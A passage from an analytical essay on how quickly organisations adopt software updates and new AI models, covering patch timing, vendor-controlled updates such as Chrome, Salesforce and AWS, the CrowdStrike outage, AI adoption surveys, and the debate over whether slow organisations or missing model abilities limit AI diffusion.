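Waiting also depends on others going first. Beattie and colleagues remark in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. Hoppe describes the same problem in models of adoption where the first adopter reveals how good a technology is. Every firm would like another to try it first, so adoption can be long delayed or never happen. In practice, some organisations have to patch immediately, and the rest learn from them.

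In autumn 2026 many organisations had less time to learn from others, because AI tools were finding serious flaws in widely used software. Some were in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and after an alert in October the authorities urged operators to update. In November the security company Calif announced that it had used AI to help find a bug in Java. Oracle released a fix, and American officials told organisations to install it. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the work on PHP had itself led to some limited outages and delays.

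The clearest case was at the US National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified information went down on 17 November. The agency said this happened during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the agency.

Several other large outages occurred in the same week, but officials and companies did not blame them all on the rush to patch. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network caused its trouble. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI had not caused it. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected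 or that a cyberattack had caused them.

A fixed waiting period will not catch every defect. Microsoft's stayed hidden for months after the rollout began, so waiting a month would not have exposed it. Organizations need a way to undo changes quickly when such faults appear, which also makes it safer to patch early.

AI-found flaws also make old versions riskier to keep. A company on a supported version can choose to patch today or in ten days, but a company whose version has passed its end of support may have no patch to install, and each newly discovered flaw adds to the risk of staying on it. In the model, g rises for exactly the machines that have gone longest without an upgrade, so a company that sensibly left a database alone for seven years may now have reason to upgrade it.

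## What happens when the vendor controls the update

The companies in the earlier cases mostly ran the software on their own machines, so they could choose when to upgrade. When the vendor controls the update, the vendor sets the date. Google has updated its Chrome browser this way since 2008, and several kinds of business software now work similarly. If lag comes mainly from customers' caution about changing a working system, it should shrink when the vendor decides when to upgrade.

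### Browsers

To update, a browser has to detect the new version, download it, install it and start running it. In 2009 the main browsers differed in how much the user had to do. Opera sent users to its website to reinstall the whole program, which typically took about ten decisions. Apple's Safari relied on the Mac's general software updater, which asked before installing. Firefox downloaded the new version itself and asked for one click. Chrome checked for updates every five hours, then downloaded and installed them in the background, which is usually called silent updating. Users had no setting to turn this off, and the new version started running the next time they restarted the browser.

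*Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) compared the four methods using Google's web server logs. A browser reports its name and version whenever it requests a page, so the logs showed what each visitor was running. The researchers counted each browser once a day for 21 days after a release, then calculated the share of a browser's users who had the newest minor version, such as Firefox 3.0.8 among everyone using Firefox 3.

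| Browser | How it updated | Best share on the newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Silently | 97% |
| Firefox | One click | 85% |
| Safari | Through the operating system's updater | 53% |
| Opera | Full reinstallation | 24% |

Firefox was ahead for the first five days, probably because it prompted users to restart immediately, while Chrome waited for them to close the browser. Some Chrome users still hadn't closed it three weeks later.

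People who chose Opera may have differed from people who chose Chrome, so the table can't show exactly how much the update method mattered. Two Safari updates make a cleaner comparison. Version 3.1.1 reached 53% of Safari 3 users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1, which required a recently patched Mac, reached only 33%. The extra requirement apparently kept a fifth of the users from updating.

The study is less informative about companies. Duebendorfer and Frei left out upgrades between major versions, which they considered a much bigger hurdle, so they measured something closer to patching than to replacing SQL Server 2016. They also could not measure Internet Explorer, then common in offices, because it did not report its minor version. They note that companies often set Windows to accept updates only from an internal server, on their own schedule.

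More recent figures cover major versions too, although Chrome now releases major versions so often that each one changes little. Google's *Making Baseline actionable with real user data* (2025) reports data from RUMvision, a service that monitors how websites work for their visitors. Across millions of page views in December 2024, new versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox often reached 95% of their users in about three months. Safari, which still depended on operating system updates, took about 19 months. For comparison, SQL Server 2019 and its successors took a little over four years to reach half of Brent Ozar's sample.

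Even with silent updates, some people keep using old versions for months. Chrome took up to 23 months to go from about 95% to 99% adoption of an update. An earlier study of Google's logs, *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010), followed the 44 browser versions with good enough records. Use of each version dropped quickly when its successor appeared, but researchers could track the remaining use for 60 to 600 days. These logs, like StatCounter's figures, record web traffic, so old versions may last longer than the data shows.

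In 2021, Google introduced Extended Stable, a slower Chrome release channel for administrators who needed more time, according to its *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. Extended Stable delivers a new version every eight weeks, with weekly security fixes in between. The main channel moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle in September 2026. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that automated AI tools and outside reports were producing more security patches. Attackers can study a fix once it appears in Chrome's public code, so Google wants it on users' machines quickly.

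The slower channel, Extended Stable, delays features by only three weeks on average. Its eight-week cycle covers four ordinary releases. Companies on it get the features in one release immediately and wait six, four and two weeks for those in the others. They also give up some protection, since Google's *Extended Stable channel* warns that complex security improvements may reach only the faster channel. Mason and Ravichandran recommend the faster channel for most of a company's users.

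### Business applications on the vendor's servers

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage sales and customer service. It upgrades all its customers three times a year, and they can't decline. Salesforce publishes the dates up to a year ahead, and each upgrade takes about five minutes of scheduled downtime.

Customers can, however, first test the new version in a sandbox, a copy of their system that they can use without affecting the live one. Salesforce says it begins upgrading sandboxes four to six weeks before live systems, but the notice can be shorter. For the Winter '27 release, Salesforce's *Admin Release Countdown* lists a sandbox preview starting on 28 August 2026 and live upgrades on 4 September, 2 October and 9 October. The first group of customers therefore had one week to test, and the others had five or six. Every customer was due to have the new version within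 six weeks of the preview.

The hypothetical insurer allowed ten weeks for regression tests and twelve for its suppliers' certification. With a Salesforce upgrade, it would have to fit that work into a few weeks or skip some of it. It would have less to check, because each upgrade contains four months of changes rather than the six years between two versions of SQL Server. But it would face this deadline three times a year, so automated tests would recover their cost sooner.

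Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, updates its system every week and saves larger changes for March and September. *A Strategic Guide to Maximizing Workday's Biannual Feature Releases*, by the consultancy Armanino, says customers get about five weeks to preview the larger changes before release. Workday's *FAQ* on release notes says the company occasionally puts small changes, such as new labels, straight into customers' live systems without a preview, and that its purchasing product, Strategic Sourcing, offers no preview.

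### The running version and the features in use

These calendars determine which version a company runs, but not whether anyone uses its new features. Workday marks each new feature as either "Automatically Available" or "Setup Required". Workday's *Concept* page on these labels lists a renamed report as an example of an "Automatically Available" feature. A "Setup Required" feature changes nothing until the customer configures it.

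Salesforce similarly distinguishes between features it switches on for users and features an administrator must enable. Its *Find, Enable, and Communicate New Features* warns that customers who don't review each release build up "feature debt", meaning useful features they already have but have never turned on.

So a hosted product has two lags. Suppose Salesforce delivers a feature in October but leaves it switched off. A customer's administrator notices it in April, and the sales managers take another six months to agree on how their teams should use it. The version lag is a few days and the feature lag is a year. A survey of software versions, like the ones that measured Windows and SQL Server, would count this customer as up to date.

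The delay between receiving an update and using its improvements can be much longer. Salesforce has kept its old interface, Classic, alongside the replacement, Lightning Experience, and adds new features only to Lightning. A company whose staff still work in Classic therefore has the latest version of Salesforce but gets almost none of its improvements.

Some vendors limit how long customers can leave a feature off. Infor, another maker of business software, lets customers postpone certain features for a set period, then enables them automatically. Infor's *Feature toggling* says the delay gives users time to prepare their data, test the feature and adjust to changes in their work. Some features in Oracle's hosted applications arrive switched off, and the customer's right to leave them off can expire. Even after it expires, Oracle's *OPT IN FEATURES WITH FUTURE EXPIRATION* notes, some features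 need further setup before employees can use them.

Infor offers this delay only for features that might require a company to change its processes. If other vendors use a similar rule, the features that require the most from a company's staff are the most likely to arrive switched off, and a fixed update calendar will speed up their adoption the least. It is hard for outsiders to find out how long these features stay off, because usually only the vendor can see its customers' settings.

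### Hosted databases

Cloud companies also run databases for customers, and they disagree about whether to force upgrades. DigitalOcean began moving customers from MySQL 8.0 to 8.4 on 30 October 2026, about six months after MySQL's developers stopped supporting the old version. Customers can choose the maintenance window for the move, but they can't stay on 8.0. The upgrade briefly disconnects the programs that use the database, so DigitalOcean advises customers to make sure those programs reconnect automatically.

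Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, charges for delay instead. When ordinary support for a database version ends, a paid service called Extended Support starts automatically and provides fixes for serious security flaws and bugs. Private DevOps, a consultancy, warns that customers may discover this only from their bill, because nothing stops working. AWS has two hosted MySQL services, RDS and Aurora, and their dates differ:

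| Service | What happens to a customer that stays on MySQL 8.0 |
|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | Forced upgrade to 8.4 from 30 October 2026 |
| Amazon RDS | Hourly charge from August 2026, rising in August 2028; paid support ends July 2029 |
| Amazon Aurora | Ordinary support until April 2028, then an hourly charge; paid support ends July 2029 |

For the older MySQL 5.7, AWS has allowed even more time. MySQL's developers stopped supporting that version in October 2023, and AWS had planned to end its own paid support in February 2027. AWS then moved the date to June 2029 without raising the price (*Amazon Aurora and RDS for MySQL expand Extended Support for MySQL 5.7*, 2026), presumably because enough customers were still not ready to upgrade. MySQL 5.7 came out in 2015, so a company could be running it on Amazon's servers more than thirteen years after its release.

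The charge is modest beside the cost of a difficult upgrade. Classmethod's *RDS MySQL 5.7 Extended Support Extended Through 2029* gives the price in one American region as 10 cents an hour for each virtual processor in the first two years and 20 cents after that. For a server with eight processors, the higher rate comes to $1,168 a month:

- 24 months at $584 = $14,016
- 40 months at $1,168 = $46,720
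- Total from March 2024 to June 2029 = $60,736

If upgrading that database would cost $400,000, as in the earlier example, the charge gives its owner little reason to hurry. A company with a hundred such servers and one standard upgrade procedure would pay about $1.4 million a year at the higher rate, so it would probably upgrade.

Both companies control the servers and could force an upgrade. AWS chose to sell customers more time before upgrading, so they can lag about as long as companies that run MySQL themselves. The host can also add a delay, since AWS's *MySQL on Amazon RDS versions* allows up to six months between the release of a new major version and its arrival on the service.

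### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike let customers keep their machines one or two versions behind as a precaution, but that setting did not cover the kind of update that failed.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. The sensor receives two kinds of update. One kind is a new version of the program, which went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could then choose whether each part of their fleet ran the newest version or one of the two before it.

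The second kind, Rapid Response Content, consists of files that describe suspicious behaviour for the installed sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent these files from the cloud so it could react quickly to new attacks. Customers could not delay them, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake made five months earlier. In February, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The company's tests used a wildcard in the last field, as did the four patterns of this type that it sent out in March and April. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value, and the mistake did no harm at first.

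One of two new patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved it because the tool also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor looked for the 21st, it read past the end of the list in memory. Part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine.

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were switched off during that time were not affected. Deliberately keeping a computer two versions behind did not protect it if it was online and running version 7.11 or later. Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again, which is within the normal weekly variation.

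A short staged rollout would probably have exposed this fault, because machines crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a message of the relevant type. If CrowdStrike had first tried the file on 1% of machines for an hour, it could have stopped the release before it reached the rest.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added tests with specific values in every field, and began releasing these files to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to watch for problems. Customers can now choose where and when the files reach their machines and subscribe to notes on what has changed. This is the company's own account, though it also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

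The new controls give customers the same dilemma that Beattie and colleagues described for patches. A hospital that holds back a file to avoid a crash also goes without protection against the newest attack.

### How far the result extends

A vendor that controls the timing can cut version lag from years to weeks, as with Chrome and Salesforce. But some of that speed probably comes from keeping each update small. A vendor that upgrades everyone at once has good reason to make small, compatible changes, because any mistake reaches all its customers within weeks. Google says one benefit of Chrome's two-week cycle is that smaller releases make it easier to find the change that broke something. If a vendor tried to impose a change as large as SAP's move from ECC to S/4HANA on the same schedule, customers would have far more work before each deadline, and many would presumably resist.

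Customers also retain more control where a bad update could do more damage. A web page that looks slightly wrong in a new browser is usually a minor nuisance, and Google's slower channel lets companies delay browser updates by an average of three weeks. A database upgrade can stop every program that depends on the database, and AWS lets customers pay to delay upgrades for years. CrowdStrike's customers got control over its fastest updates only after one of them caused enormous damage. This suggests vendors sometimes give customers too little control at first and correct the mistake after a failure.

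A forecaster needs to know more than whether a product runs on the vendor's servers. The version lag depends on how long the vendor keeps the old version available and what it charges to use it, and providers of hosted AI models make the same choice. The feature lag depends on how much work the customer must do before the new feature is useful, which the vendor's release schedule barely affects.

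## How fast companies change AI models and the work done with them

Companies that use AI face the same two delays as Salesforce's customers: the time until a new version reaches them, and the time until they do anything new with it. Many start using a new model within weeks of its release. Far fewer have rebuilt their work around AI, and people disagree about whether this is because companies change slowly or the models can't yet do enough.

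### Moving to a new model

Employees who use a chat product such as ChatGPT normally get the provider's default model, so they switch models when the provider changes the default. A program that sends requests directly to a model usually specifies a version, and it keeps using that version until someone edits the program or the provider withdraws the version.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had retired it in ChatGPT by spring 2026, so ChatGPT's users had to switch to other models. But Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that GPT-4o, by then almost two years old, was still the most common model in the requests that companies' programs made in March 2026.

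A change of default can also lead people to use abilities they have ignored. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided automatically when to think, and use of thinking models rose sharply. Limited access was probably an obstacle as well as habit. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers in April 2025, and free users had little access to the best models.

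Programs move to new models more gradually. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software, analysed usage data from the AI programs of more than a thousand customers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used by 17% of these customers in its first month. But in March 2026, 19% still used the previous version, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% used GPT-4o. More than 70% used at least three models, and the share using more than six had nearly doubled.

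Companies have a good reason not to move a working program to a new model, since they would have to check it again. Datadog describes old models as a growing burden because each one needs its own testing, but it sells tools for managing that burden.

Reaching 17% in a month looks more than ten times as fast as SQL Server, whose recent versions took a year or more to reach 10%. However, Datadog counted organisations, while Brent Ozar counted servers. Suppose 100 companies each run 20 AI programs, and 17 of the companies try a new model in one program:

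- share of companies using the new model: 17 / 100 = 17%
- share of programs using it: 17 / 2,000 = 0.85%

Ozar's method is closer to counting programs than counting companies, so SQL Server 2022 would probably have reached 10% much sooner in a count of companies. Datadog also left out organisations that don't run AI programs, and says its customers are keener on cloud services than most companies. A company can add a new model without giving up an old one, so the 17% includes companies that replaced nothing.

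Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and providers charge for. It used 2025 data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many providers' models through one connection. Almost all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months.

| Product | What the source counted | How fast it spread |
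|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Organisations with any use | 17% in the first month |
| Newest Anthropic model on OpenRouter | Paid tokens | Nearly all within two months |
| iOS 18 (iPhone system) | Eligible iPhones | 50% in five weeks, 70% in five months |
| SQL Server 2019 and 2022 | Servers | 10% in a year to a year and a half |

OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers probably switch faster than a typical bank or insurer. A few heavy users can also shift most of the tokens by changing models. In the same data, the shift between Google's models was less complete. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost more than half of Gemini's tokens within about a month of its successors' arrival but remained the most used Gemini model.

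These figures are compatible with Datadog's, because an organisation that sends 99% of its tokens to a new model and 1% to an old one counts as a user of both. A company appears to take weeks or months to start using a new model, even allowing for the differences in counting. Moving its last program off the old model can take much longer, as upgrading Facebook's last MySQL servers did, unless the provider withdraws the model first.

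### How many companies use AI, and how much

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the broadest regular count of American companies, goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of respondents said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, which includes tasks such as drafting emails. The figure rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

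On the broader question, 17.3% of businesses used AI in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later results may not be strictly comparable because, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, an executive order led the U.S. Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question from 19 October.

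Businesses slightly underestimated how soon they would adopt AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The October figure was above that range. Their expectations in early 2025 had been about right, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026).

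The national figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October, according to Willison's six-survey average. Modern Distribution Management's *Census* reports that in the surveys from December to May, 18% of businesses used AI, and these businesses accounted for 32% of employment.

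Other surveys find much more use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of the firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A company can therefore count as an AI user in either survey while doing nearly all its work as before.

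OpenAI measures companies' use of its product more directly. *How Organizations Use AI*, dated August 2026, tracks organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that an employer buys and administers centrally, between January 2024 and March 2026. The amount of text the product generated for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among those that had joined by June 2025.

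From those two figures, one can work out how much of the growth came from existing customers. If the total in June 2025 was 1 unit, then by March 2026 the earlier customers were generating 4 units and all customers together 7:

- growth among existing customers: 4 − 1 = 3 units
- text generated for new customers: 7 − 4 = 3 units

So half the growth came from organisations that already had the product. They evidently kept finding more work for it, though not necessarily four times as much, because newer models may write longer answers to the same question. Epoch AI gives this as a possible reason for some of the growth in OpenAI's total use in 2024.

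The study covers one product, so it misses employees' personal accounts, programs that call OpenAI's models directly, and all use of rival models. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and the company has an interest in showing that its product is spreading. But OpenAI can observe usage that executives answering a survey have to estimate.

The heaviest users often had the least power to reorganise their company. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. Message counts don't measure importance, since one message from a chief executive may matter more than ten from a trainee. But they suggest that much of the use was individuals speeding up their own tasks. More than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical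 writing in a given week.

### How far companies have changed their work

A stricter measure comes from the annual reports of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI from these reports for 2016 to 2025. They then had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each company from 1 to 5:

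1. The company mentions no current use of AI.
2. It is exploring AI or using it in limited areas.
3. It uses AI in specific products or processes, but does not emphasise any financial effect.
4. It uses AI in production and expects explicit results, such as lower costs.
5. AI is central to its strategy and embedded across the business.

Only scores of 4 and 5 count as adoption. Adoption rose from 5% of companies in 2022 to 21% in 2025, and 11% of companies scored a 5. Two-thirds of the companies that scored a 5 were technology firms. Judging from the industry figures, only about one in eight companies outside the technology sector had adopted AI.

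| Industry, 2025 | Not mentioned or exploring | Score 3 | In production | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Healthcare equipment and services | 17% | 51% | 26% | 6% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Utilities | 61% | 35% | 3% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues' label for a score of 3, the pilot stage, can be misleading. Fiserv, which provides payment technology, scored a 3 even though it reported using AI for customer service, analytics and fraud prevention. Some of the banks in that group may also rely on AI every day without telling investors how much money it saves. Some of the AI used by companies in the top group is older than ChatGPT. Meta, for example, scored a 5 partly for systems that rank posts and recommend content.

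Yu and colleagues chose annual reports because American law prohibits materially misleading statements in them, though companies have reasons to make their AI plans sound impressive. Across industries, their scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's results, so both methods show mostly the same industries ahead.

AI has shown little sign yet of changing how many people companies employ. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months. About 18% of businesses used AI at the time. Even if every business that reported an effect used AI, roughly three quarters of AI users saw none.

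AI's effect on employment may depend on how a company uses it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, that firms which used AI in more business functions, or invested more in putting it into operation, were more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for those differences, they found no significant link between using AI in more of the workers' tasks and job cuts. These results fit the idea that reorganising a whole function affects employment more than giving its staff a better tool does.

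AI agents could change work more than chat does, but companies were still learning how to use them in 2026. In the ChatGPT Enterprise study, tools other than agents generated the overwhelming majority of the text up to March. Datadog found that the share of organisations using agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents) rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% a year later. Many of these agents were simple, with 59% of requests to them involving only one call to another service.

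Some of the companies furthest ahead in using AI have cut back before expanding. For the Fortune article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at companies that ranked highly in the magazine's survey of AI use. Salesforce had built hundreds of agents for its own operations, then concentrated on a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents before deciding that the count was a poor measure of how its work had changed.

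The mining company Freeport-McMoRan used AI agents to process its sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load. Over six months, the agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reported significant savings and planned to extend the system to other lines. This was quick adoption for a process involving so much money, but invoicing was only one of about ten areas where the company was introducing agents.

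Executives' expectations are hard to reconcile. Lazzaro cites a Deloitte survey from August 2026 in which 74% of leaders expected companies to redesign nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years, though only 16% said they were prepared. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4% over three years. Redesigning nearly half of a company's processes for such a small gain would be a poor investment, but these executives had answered by early 2026, and better models may have raised expectations since then.

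### The case that organisations set the pace

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a technology's availability from its use. A provider can release a new AI product to everyone on the same day, but people still need time to change their habits, find out what it is good for, and learn to avoid its mistakes. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most used it infrequently, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

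In the 1990s, people had to buy a computer and wait for internet connections to become cheaper and faster. AI is available instantly on equipment people already own, which Narayanan and Kapoor think has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They argue that the rest of the process still depends on how fast organisations change, and that better models won't remove that constraint.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. At first, many factories used a large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, so the work stayed much the same. The large gains came after owners rearranged their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy,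 and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied companies that were moving from mainframes, large central computers, to networks of smaller machines. The new hardware was often cheaper, but companies also had to rewrite their programs and work out new procedures, which the economists called co-invention. Companies with the most complicated systems faced the highest costs, so they could be slow to move even when they had much to gain. *How Organizations Use AI* cites this work to support the view that buying a technology is only the start of using it well.

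If clerks who answer complaints get chatbots but still handle every letter, the company could save a few minutes per letter. To save more, it has to decide which complaints need no clerk, give the system access to customers' records, and make someone responsible for wrong refunds. A better model may write better letters, but it can't make those decisions without the company's permission.

Anthropic's data on business customers gives this view some support. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies' programs used Claude and found that customers were not very sensitive to price. The most common tasks tended to cost more than rarer ones. For complex work, however, the model needed the right background information, and the report suggests that some companies would have to modernise their data to supply it.

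*The Deployment Wall* goes further, attributing failed AI projects mainly to problems with data, access, security and governance rather than to the models. It cites an MIT study in which about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profits. The paper's author works for a technology services company and draws largely on his own experience, so the paper is weaker evidence than the usage data. Pilots could also fail because the model wasn't good enough, so the failure rate alone can't establish which explanation is right.

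### The case that the models were missing abilities

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope". He argues that a model with all the abilities of a human worker would enter companies faster than people do. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and take over skills that other copies had already learned there. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't be sure how good the person is, whereas they could copy a model they had already tested.

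Patel argued that companies hire people all the time, so they would readily buy equally capable AI. He estimated that office and professional workers earned tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, and that the AI laboratories' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that. He concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

Patel thinks the most important ability AI models lack is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who must judge whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel replies that this would take a separate training project for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every similar small task, whereas a human assistant would learn from a few corrections.

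Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares AI to immigrants. Byrnes argues that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants start contributing to their new country's economy at once, and that AI with the same abilities could do the same. In replies to comments on his post *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*, he says economists tend to picture future AI as a new kind of machine. He thinks a growing population is the better comparison, because people find work for themselves and create demand for other people's work.

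*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also objects to their choice of comparisons, arguing that AI resembles search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. That seems a fair comparison for chatbots, which people can use without asking anyone else to change, but smartphones are less useful for predicting how quickly a bank will let AI approve loans. The essay also argues that slow adoption is mainly evidence about institutions, not the technology, so it mostly accepts the forecast of slow diffusion.

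### Where the two sides disagree

The comparison with immigrants leaves out much of what happens when a person starts a job. The employer issues a contract, opens accounts, decides which files the new employee may see, and appoints someone to check the work. Immigrant doctors often have to requalify before they can practise. Companies have long done this for people, with references, trial periods and a clear understanding of who is responsible, but they have much less experience of doing it for AI. *The Deployment Wall* cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lacked single sign-on, a standard way of controlling which systems each employee can open.

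Supervision also takes work. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI. They found little opposition to the tools. Where use stayed limited, the main reasons were compliance rules, tools that suited some roles better than others, and the pressure of ordinary work. Staff remained accountable for code AI had written, and some were anxious about having to understand it well enough to answer for it. The study covers only one company, but AI is unusually strong at software development, so other kinds of work may well need at least as much checking.

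However, permissions and supervision can't easily explain a delay of decades. A company usually gives a new employee access within days and trusts them with important work within months. Supervision also depends partly on ability, since managers check people less as they prove reliable. If staff spend hours checking a model's code because it sometimes makes subtle mistakes, a better model would need less checking. Some of what looks like organisational delay is therefore due to the model's limited ability, although a better model would not settle who is legally responsible for its mistakes.

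Patel's argument from revenue also has a weakness, because the laboratories' revenue depends on price as well as on what their models can do. He expects fierce competition between AI companies to continue, which could push the price of a task far below what a person would be paid to do it. If a model did $100 worth of work for $1, revenue would understate its contribution a hundredfold. The gap he described was large enough that it probably did reflect missing abilities in 2025, but revenue is only a rough measure of how much was missing.

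Both sides agree on more than their language suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a system can't read it. Patel says people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. They disagree about whether AI will learn to acquire that knowledge as a new employee does, and about how large the remaining obstacles would be if it did.

That disagreement leads to different predictions. If slow organisational change limits adoption, a much better model should make little immediate difference, and companies that have already reorganised their data and procedures should gain the most from it. If the limit is abilities that models lack, use should rise quickly at many companies as soon as models gain them. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all office work. Narayanan and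 Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if AI methods keep improving rapidly.

The ChatGPT Enterprise data offers some evidence for Patel's side. Use accelerated in early 2026 among companies that joined in 2024 and 2025 alike. If each company had to learn gradually how to use the product, the earlier group should have sped up first. The study attributes the acceleration to something that affected customers generally. A better model is an obvious candidate, but a new feature or a general rise in enthusiasm could have had the same effect.

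The history of thinking models in ChatGPT fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since a useful ability went almost unused for a year. But OpenAI fixed this by changing the product, without waiting for any customer to reorganise. Providers can overcome some habits this way, but they can't change a customer's approval process.

The differences between industries don't clearly support either explanation. Most banks in the S&P 500 study scored a 3, while most software companies scored a 5. This gap fits the organisational explanation, because banks have more rules to follow, but it also fits Patel's, because software companies do the kind of work that AI does best.

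Models have improved greatly since December 2025, and METR was still measuring exponential progress in some abilities in November 2026. So far, companies that already have AI have increased their use of it much faster than other companies have adopted it. The text generated for companies using ChatGPT Enterprise grew sevenfold in nine months, whereas the share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in eleven months. Effects on the whole business have been the slowest to appear, and early in 2026 most executives still saw no effect on productivity.

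A clearer test would follow the same companies through the release of a much better model. Researchers would record beforehand how well each company had organised its data and permissions, then measure how much more work the AI did and whether costs fell. If the well-prepared companies gained far more, poor organisation would seem to be the main limit. If unprepared companies gained almost as much, Patel and Byrnes would have the better explanation. AI providers hold much of the usage data the test would need, but they would have to combine it with records that only their customers have.

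## How agents that learn on the job would be rolled out

Patel and Byrnes may be right that companies would use far more AI if it could learn on the job. A company would still have to let its agents learn, and the work this takes depends on where the lessons are stored.

Suppose the insurer uses an agent to answer complaints, and a manager tells it that refunds above $500 need her signature. The agent could write the rule in a file and read the file before answering the next complaint. The provider could instead adjust the model's weights for this insurer alone, so that the agent follows the rule without reading the file. Or the provider could use pooled learning, which combines the correction with lessons from thousands of other companies to train one model for them all. A shop's agent might then start asking for signatures on refunds that its staff approve every day.

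| | Agent with notes | Weights adapted for one customer | Pooled learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Text that the model reads | A private copy of the model | The model that every customer uses |
| Who decides when | The agent, while memory is on | Usually the customer | The provider |
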